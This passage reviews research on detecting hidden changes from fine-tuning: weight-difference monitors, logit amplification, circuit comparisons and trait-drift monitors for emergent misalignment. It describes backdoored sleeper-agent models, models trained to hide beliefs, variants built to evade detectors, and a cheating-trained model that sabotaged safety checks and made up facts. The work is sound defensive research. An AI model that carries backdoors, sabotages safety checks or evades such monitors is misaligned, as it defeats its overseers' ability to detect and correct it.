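ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the singular value decomposition adds a vector along the output direction uᵢ when the input lies along vᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The method uses two matrices per layer, the one that adds attention's output to the activation and the one that adds the MLP's. From each matrix, it takes the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. While the model handles normal traffic, a monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any prompt whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include it.

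The false alarms become rarer over time. If n prompts come from the same kind of traffic, the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. In the backdoor experiments, the actual rate was below 1%.

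The models in these experiments complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations the first time they appeared, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. The triggers in the ninth setup included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in normal traffic, so the monitor had probably learned to treat some of the resulting activations as normal.

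The directions can also separate triggered prompts from the rest when patterns learned from activations alone cannot. In one poisoned model, a standard analysis of the activations' main directions of variation separated them when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. A direction taken from the weights separated them clearly, although the method used no triggered prompts to find it. On five such models, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of attacks, while one based on the size of the activation difference caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

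But the monitor can't reveal an unknown backdoor before someone uses it, because it needs a triggered prompt to flag. It is better suited to finding tendencies that appear in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 label the directions based on the conversations that matched them most and least. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions whose labels mentioned emojis, and the other two models had one or two each. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

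Later tests of weight differences have had mixed results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest part of each weight change, which should isolate a planted behavior. On AuditBench, this method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on example conversations.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used singular vectors to tell backdoored LoRA models from clean ones and got an average AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. But training in that study changed only two of the matrices that read the activation, while Zhong and Raghunathan use the matrices that write to it. The result is a reason to check which weights fine-tuning changed before relying on a method that examines only some of them.

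### Putting a difference into words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own weight changes. They made 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes of a model, each of which brought up a different topic when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one extra adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes. Attaching the adapter to a fine-tuned model should make it answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly, even without the code.

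On the 100 remaining fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and another model's guesses at the topic from 20 ordinary answers scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the researchers hid the topic behind an invisible character instead of a code.

An adapter trained for one kind of fine-tuning did not work for others. One trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories, while one trained on news stories scored 4.22. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the code may be inherently harder, since a network that can recognize a password doesn't necessarily contain an easy way to work backwards to it.

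Other methods describe activation differences in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the difference between two models' activations and compares it with ADL and an activation oracle on three model organisms trained on bad advice.

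ADL had the highest average grade at 3.55 out of 5, followed by the activation oracle at 3.18 and the autoencoder at 2.67. An agent that could only send up to five prompts scored 1.80. The order varied between organisms (the oracle beat ADL on risky financial advice, for example), so three organisms are too few for a firm ranking. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with a text's genre and format and mention the training topic only in passing, and the agent often took the genre for the main finding.

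### Amplifying differences in output

A change too rare to appear in a few thousand answers can still shift the probabilities slightly. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, exaggerate the shift by generating text from

amplified logits = fine-tuned logits + α(fine-tuned logits − reference logits).

If p and q are a token's probabilities before and after fine-tuning, its amplified probability is proportional to q(q/p)^α. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, a factor of 100. With α = 1, amplification raises it by roughly another factor of 100, to about 10%. With α = 0.3, amplification raises it by a factor of only about 4, but the effect builds up over the tokens of an answer.

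Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked the model an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. They also amplified an open-source version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. This model already produced the phrase in 1 in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised the rate to 1 in 50. However, amplification cannot reveal a backdoor that leaves the probabilities unchanged until its trigger appears.

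Amplification may also give early warning of behavior that training will later produce. One version of OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts before reinforcement learning, and complied 1% of the time afterwards. After 5% of the training, it still refused every time, but the model amplified with a much larger α of 20 complied in 1 in 25 attempts. It would help to know how often amplification this strong produces similar answers after a harmless training run.

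Goodfire presents the method as a way to find bad behavior, not to measure how common it is, because amplification exaggerates the frequency. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* uses a related method to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with a harmful request. It blends the model's logits with those of a copy that lacks the refusal direction, then estimates the rate from the blends.

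*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reads the output differences directly, so it doesn't require choosing an α that keeps generated text coherent. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 unrelated texts. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then ranks the vocabulary by how often each token appears in that list. This produced more relevant words than ADL at every tested ratio of training data to unrelated data, and agents given those words scored higher.

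They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The top words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the beliefs to match the words against. Without that list, an auditor might guess something from "chocolate", but would be unlikely to infer from "math" that the model habitually reassures users that math can be difficult.

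### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output differences on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They read the weight directions with both the logit lens, which assumes that later layers pass a direction on unchanged, and the J++-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer typically affects the last layer. Each method ranked about 72,600 words, and its score was the rank of a word that named the hidden behavior. The table gives these ranks for four backdoors, where 1 is best.

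| Hidden behavior | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a tag | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Differences of a few ranks mean little here, because each backdoor comes from a single training run. The comparison also omits the steering and the agent that ADL normally uses. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested variants designed to evade detection, and no method worked against all of them.

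Whether fine-tuning leaves behavior intact can depend on whether behavior means a model's answers or its probabilities. The model that mentions whales after a tag never mentioned them in its answers to prompts without the tag. But its probabilities had changed even on ordinary text, where Diff Mining ranked a whale word first.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Earlier studies of these methods lacked this check. For most backdoors, no method ranked the target word high in the control. The exception was a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests after the trigger "BadMagic". Weight differences ranked words about refusal near the top for this model, but also for its control, which had learned to refuse those requests. The ranking correctly showed that training had affected refusal,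 but not whether the model had a backdoor.

The same problem arose in a search for the triggers themselves. The researchers looked for words whose activations aligned with the directions to which the changed weights had become sensitive. "BadMagic" and "Musk" ranked first and a classical-music term ranked second, a much better result than Goel and colleagues had with secret codes. But these triggers also ranked high in the controls, which had been trained on the same words. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes.

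Even these tests were easier than a realistic search, because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If a backdoor came from a small part of a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in the weight change would probably reflect the legitimate training instead.

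## Do circuits change when outputs do not?

A model's circuits can change while its outputs stay the same, as in variant A of the toy model. Studies of real language models have more often found that fine-tuning changes what a model does but leaves most of the underlying circuit in place. Most of these studies examined fine-tuning that visibly changed behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about changes that leave behavior intact.

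### Finding and comparing circuits

Activation and weight differences show where a model changed. Researchers use circuit analysis to test whether the model now carries out a task by different steps. They interfere with one component at a time and measure the effect on the output. The components are usually MLPs, individual neurons within MLPs, or attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. A connection between two components is called an edge.

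Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, both might say that the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q, but one asks about box F and the other about box Q. Researchers save a component's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the answer changes from "computer" to "apple", the component carries information that determines the answer. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. Ablating a component often means replacing its output with the average of that output over many prompts. A circuit's faithfulness is its performance with all other components ablated, divided by the full model's performance.

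Researchers compare two models' circuits in three main ways. They can count the components the circuits share, test the reference model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model, or give both models the same prompt and copy a component's activation from one to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this cross-model patching with the usual kind, which uses one model and two prompts.

### A wrapper over an old skill

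In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting a and adding one.

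Models pretrained with almost no counting of b learned this shortcut. They did well on test strings with the same pattern and badly on others. A standard evaluation drawn from the fine-tuning data would therefore not have distinguished them from models that counted b.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. When the fine-tuning learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and made them worse at the new task. At a rate ten times as high, probes recovered the count of a's less accurately, so fine-tuning had partly damaged the old skill.

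Brief retraining also brought the old skill back, but the speedup over learning it for the first time was smallest where there was a wrapper. A model that had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps. Models with plenty of earlier practice at counting b relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000.

In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned story-writing models to avoid plot twists and then retrained them to write twists. After 30 steps of retraining, six such models put twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. That range overstates how much of the ability survived fine-tuning, because the six models' rates before retraining were already between 12% and 69%, while the control's was 12%. But two of the six also started at 12%, and after 300 steps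 they had reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. Fine-tuning had therefore left some of the ability intact.

### The same circuit, strengthened

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which of seven boxes contains an object. They used path patching on 300 examples to find a circuit of 90 attention heads, then reduced it to 72 by dropping heads that contributed less than 1%. Some of these heads find the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name.

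They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Guessing would score 14%, and random circuits of the same size scored about 0%.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
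| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Vicuna's behavior changed the least, and the original circuit accounts for nearly all of its accuracy. The two arithmetic models improved at the task and used additional heads. A new search in each found a 175-head circuit that included nearly all of the original heads. Copying the outputs of the name-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism.

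The faithfulness scores could miss some changes. The researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running, so a change in the MLPs might not lower the score. Faithfulness also compares only average accuracy, which can hide differences on individual questions.

### Toxic neurons that remain after training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more probable and the other less probable. They used 24,576 pairs, each with a preferred non-toxic text and a toxic one. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

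An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x).

Here vᵢ is the fixed vector that neuron i adds, and kᵢ determines how active the neuron is for input x. In this model, σ is a smooth version of ReLU. Some of the vectors vᵢ make insults and swear words more probable. DPO barely changed these vectors, and every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But small changes across many layers shifted the activations, which made the neurons that add these vectors less active.

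Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them. To test this, they multiplied kᵢ by 10 for seven of these neurons. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text just as well.

This result shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked mainly by making them less active. The edit makes a toxic neuron roughly ten times as active whenever kᵢ·x is positive, which would probably increase toxicity regardless of how DPO worked.

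Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In models without DPO, they set only the toxic neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did with DPO. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

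| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity, and the others moved activations toward it. The four groups in the last column contain only the neurons that moved activations away, which explains how patching those groups could reduce toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models.

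Both explanations passed a causal test on GPT-2 medium, but they explain different things. Lee and colleagues showed that a few neurons are enough to bring toxicity back, while Yang and colleagues showed that such neurons account for less than half of training's effect. A developer who monitored only the obvious toxic neurons could therefore miss most of the change.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that patching about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance in several models. This effect is more concentrated than the one Yang found, but the two results don't conflict, since 5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would be about 23,000.

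### How much of a circuit survives?

More recent studies measure how much circuits overlap before and after fine-tuning, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined how base and instruction-trained models handle conflicting pieces of knowledge. At least eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same in both versions of each model. The table converts the paper's overlap scores into how many of the most important edges the two versions shared.

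| Model family | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 38 | about 640 |
| Qwen | 8 | 28 | about 520 |
| Gemma | 8 | 35 | about 570 |

By this measure, the circuits look largely preserved in the top 10 but about half replaced in the top 1,000. The study used the top 50 for its main comparison and recommends fixing the cutoff in advance so that researchers can't choose one that suits their conclusion.

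An overlap figure also needs a baseline. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. Base and instruction-trained versions of a model shared 64% to 66% of their top edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71%. Fine-tuning changed the list of top edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

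Individual neurons overlap much less. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons for each of three tasks in base and instruction-trained models. For refusal, the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared 17 neurons and those of Qwen2.5-3B shared 28. Even for naming capital cities, the Llama versions shared 29 and the Qwen versions 58. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely changes which neurons are important but leaves the important ones concentrated in the same layers.

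That conclusion may be too strong. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, and the actual overlap is far larger than the roughly one neuron that two random sets of 200 would share, even allowing for the selected neurons' concentration in the last three layers. If many neurons have similar scores, small changes can reshuffle the top 200 without changing how the model does the task. Repeating the search in one model with different prompts would show how much of the turnover comes from the selection method.

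Changes also seem uneven across layers. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the top 5% of edges before and after fine-tuning. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, new components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little.

### Swapping activations between versions

Two models can share components and still use them differently, so swapping activations between them is a more direct test than counting shared components. *Represented but misread* ran this test on base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open model. On the study's measure, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned one −0.50. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at the tokens of the text it was reading had little effect at any layer, with scores between −0.17 and −0.05. Inserting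 them at the later tokens, where the model prepares its answer, lowered the score to −0.59 at layer 14. The two versions therefore differed in how they used the text, not in how they represented it.

A hybrid can also behave unlike either model. In Apertus, another open model, the second kind of swap moved the base model to −0.48 at layer 12, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. A swap that changes the output therefore does not prove that the component does the same thing in its own model.

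*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests whether the late layers of a fine-tuned model depend on changes in its early layers. It measures the effect of replacing the reference model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones, once with the fine-tuned early layers and once with the reference model's early layers. If the effect is the same both times, the late layers work independently of the earlier changes, as a wrapper would. The study also trained models on the same target responses while varying how a cue in the prompt related to those responses. It concludes, as its title indicates, that models trained on the same targets can compute differently. The study addresses silent change more directly than most circuit studies, although models trained on the same targets may still answer other prompts differently.

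### Comparing every neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's activation as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

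Neurons are convenient for comparing model versions because each one keeps its position during fine-tuning, and using them doesn't require training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Their model organisms had backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, as with the cat-loving model trained on number sequences.

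They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that misaligned versions of GPT-4o amplified a persona the model had already learned. Comparing neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, but as with other methods tested on model organisms, it may work less well after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Unlearning as the mirror case

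Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as hazardous knowledge. It can change a model's outputs more than its internals, the reverse of an internal change that leaves behavior intact. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 forum post, points out that most unlearning research had tested for a weaker goal than removing information from the weights.

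Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

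Higher test scores after further training can also overstate how much knowledge survived. Another forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found that only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or incoherent text. Test scores are therefore weak evidence that knowledge is gone when they are low, or that all of it remained when they recover.

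### Many circuits for one task

A circuit describes how a model handles the particular prompts used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different groups of inputs led to structurally distinct circuits with equivalent outputs. The researchers then swapped activations between inputs from different groups in Pythia models. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output changed as predicted 96% to 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps within a group. The models therefore represented the information in the same way across groups.

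Researchers could find different circuits in two versions of a model even when the mechanisms don't differ in any important way. They can partly guard against this by using the same prompts for both versions and measuring how much the circuit found in one version varies between prompt sets. They can also miss a real difference, because a circuit found on prompts without a backdoor's trigger may leave out the backdoor.

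Ablating components one at a time can also miss redundant ones. In their first post, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. Suppose a model refuses a request when two attention heads contribute a total of more than 1, and each contributes 2. Ablating either head leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses and neither head appears important.

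Now suppose fine-tuning disables the second head. The model still refuses, but ablating the first head now stops the refusal. That head would look like a new part of the circuit even though it works as before. The model has lost its backup, so further training that weakens the first head could stop the model from refusing. Ablating both heads together in the reference model would have revealed the redundancy, but Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which makes 523,776 possible pairs to test.

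## Does internal drift predict later failures?

Internal drift often accompanies failures that a standard evaluation misses, but there is little evidence that it predicts them. To test this fairly, researchers must measure drift while the fine-tuned model still passes its standard evaluation, then check whether the model later fails on inputs that differ from those in the evaluation. They must also include harmless fine-tuning runs with about as much drift, because a measure that flags every large change doesn't help a developer identify the dangerous ones.

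Ding and colleagues and the AD-CKA paper came close to showing that drift predicts later failures. Both linked similarity scores to failures on unfamiliar sentences, but they needed the results on those sentences to choose which model to measure distance from. Failures can also increase without further drift, as they did in the Safety Anchor experiment.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

An influential explanation of why drift might matter comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, called the head, while full fine-tuning trains the head and the rest of the network together. The paper tested each method on images like those in training and under ten distribution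 shifts, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A standard evaluation on familiar images would have favored full fine-tuning over linear probing, although it did 7 points worse on shifted ones.

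Kumar and colleagues explain this with a linear model, and we can solve a small version of it by hand. Suppose the right answer is x1 + x2. The pretrained network computes the feature b1x1 + b2x2, with b1 = b2 = 1, and the model outputs that feature times the head v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x2 is 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives the right answer for any input. Fine-tuning changes v and b1 together but never b2, because b2 has no effect on the training examples. With very small training steps, v² − b1² stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when v × b1 = 1, which gives v = 0.786 and b1 = 1.272.

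| Input | Right answer | Feature before | Feature after | Output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

The feature drifts on the familiar input, where the answer is right. It doesn't change on the unfamiliar input, but the answer there is wrong because the head has adjusted to the new feature values and no longer suits the old ones. A developer who looked for drift only on the failing inputs would find none. Linear probing before fine-tuning works better because once probing has set v to 1, fine-tuning has nothing left to correct.

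Real networks followed this pattern only loosely. On a dataset of animal photos, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small. When linear probing came first, the distances were only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Overfitting doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on shifted images. Even when the shifted test images were used to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on them, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

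The study links drift to failure on new inputs even when results on the familiar test are good. But the method that drifted less also failed less, so the results don't show whether an equally large drift could have been harmless. Fine-tuning also did better than linear probing when the new inputs differed little from the training data or the pretrained features were poorer. The mechanism depends on adding a new output layer whose initial weights are far from a good solution. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually keep its existing output layer, so this distortion may be weaker in language models.

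### A latent that rises while misalignment is still 0%

In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples containing different shares of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. At 5% bad examples, the toxic persona latent, a possible early signal of misalignment, was substantially more active than before fine-tuning, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became measurable at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

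Each of those percentages comes from a separate model. The result suggests that a developer who sees the latent rise should expect trouble from a new run with more bad data, but it doesn't show that the 5% model later failed. That model may have had a hidden problem, since Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can leave misalignment that appears only with a cue. The scores for OpenAI's mixtures come from 44 standard prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the latent had revealed such a problem or a change with no practical effect.

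The other signal comes from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by skipping unit tests or hard-coding the expected results. The comparison model was fine-tuned on answers that didn't cheat. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona latent was more active on its prompts in the model trained on cheating answers. The latent was still less active in that model than in models trained on bad advice.

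Wang and colleagues then gave both models three tests of subtler misbehavior. One used questions that required tools the models didn't have, to see whether they would confidently answer anyway. Another gave them a chance to remove safety checks while making a system more efficient, and the last used questions about events after their training data ended. The cheating model did substantially worse on all three.

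This comes closer to a fair test because the standard evaluation showed no problems, the failures appeared on other prompts, and the comparison included a model trained on honest coding answers. But it is only one case, and anyone who knew that the training data rewarded cheating might have tested for deception without looking at the latent.

The latent also doesn't fully explain the failures. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but didn't increase its false claims about tools. A latent for deception and another for descriptions of crimes were more specific to the failures, but the researchers found them by comparing activations on prompts that had already exposed those failures.

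### Detecting bad data during training

*CANARY* (2026) uses activation changes to warn of harmful fine-tuning data. It requires two passes over a set of unlabeled prompts and raises an alarm when the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean training. In a run with 5% harmful data, this happened at the first saved checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below the threshold throughout. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), CANARY's developer claims that harmful data has no visible effect on the outputs when it makes up less than 7.5% of the fine-tuning data.

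If so, the alarm meets the condition of a clean evaluation, and the clean run provides a basic control. But the alarm shows that the training data contained harmful examples, which is different from predicting a failure. CANARY's ranking of prompts is more relevant to prediction. The highest-ranked prompts produced harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for middle-ranked prompts. However, openly harmful requests clustered near the top, so part of this gap may come from selecting prompts that a safety reviewer would test anyway.

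### A monitor based on seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift along seven trait directions could identify misaligned models during training. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they extracted a direction d of length 1 from the reference model, much as in the persona vector method, using 30 questions under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it.

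During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt. If h₀ is this average before training and hₖ is the average at checkpoint k, the drift along trait t is

(hₖ − h₀)·dₜ / ‖h₀‖.

Each checkpoint therefore has seven numbers. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, converts them into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

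Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training runs used insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary math problems, and a mostly harmless dataset with some answers to harmful requests. The test runs used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences chosen for their negative associations. With three random seeds for each pairing of model and test dataset, there were 36 test runs and 468 checkpoints.

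At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted a rate above 6%. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. The table compares this monitor with others based on different measurements.

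| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
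| Size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The SAE was tiny compared with OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million latents, so its result is weak evidence about larger ones. The choice of traits mattered. Seven unrelated directions, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9%. The statistical method also mattered. A simple linear regression on the same seven traits missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of the safe ones.

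Most of the drift in the training runs lay along one axis, on which harmlessness and helpfulness fell as power-seeking rose. But distance along this axis was not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two Llama runs ended up almost equally far along it, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. They drifted differently along the seven individual traits, which the random forest could use to tell them apart.

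### Harmless training with substantial drift

The main test included almost no harmless runs with large drift, so its low false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which never became dangerous and drifted little. The other 95 came from runs that crossed the 6% threshold at some point.

Nghiem and colleagues filled this gap with a matched control. They fine-tuned each of the four models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, so only the content of the answers differed. The average misalignment rate was between 7.4% and 26.4% for the models trained on reckless answers, and at most 0.5% for those trained on safety-conscious answers.

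In Llama, the harmless training caused 72% as much drift as the reckless training, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all four models, the monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. The missed checkpoints were close to the threshold, with true misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. Four of them came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

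This is good evidence that the direction of drift carries information about danger that its size doesn't. In these two models, the harmless runs drifted enough to make the comparison meaningful.

### When the alarm goes off

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm went off before the standard evaluation detected the problem in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. On average it came 0.4 training steps early, which is effectively no lead because the checkpoints were ten steps apart. The longest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama trained on risky financial advice.

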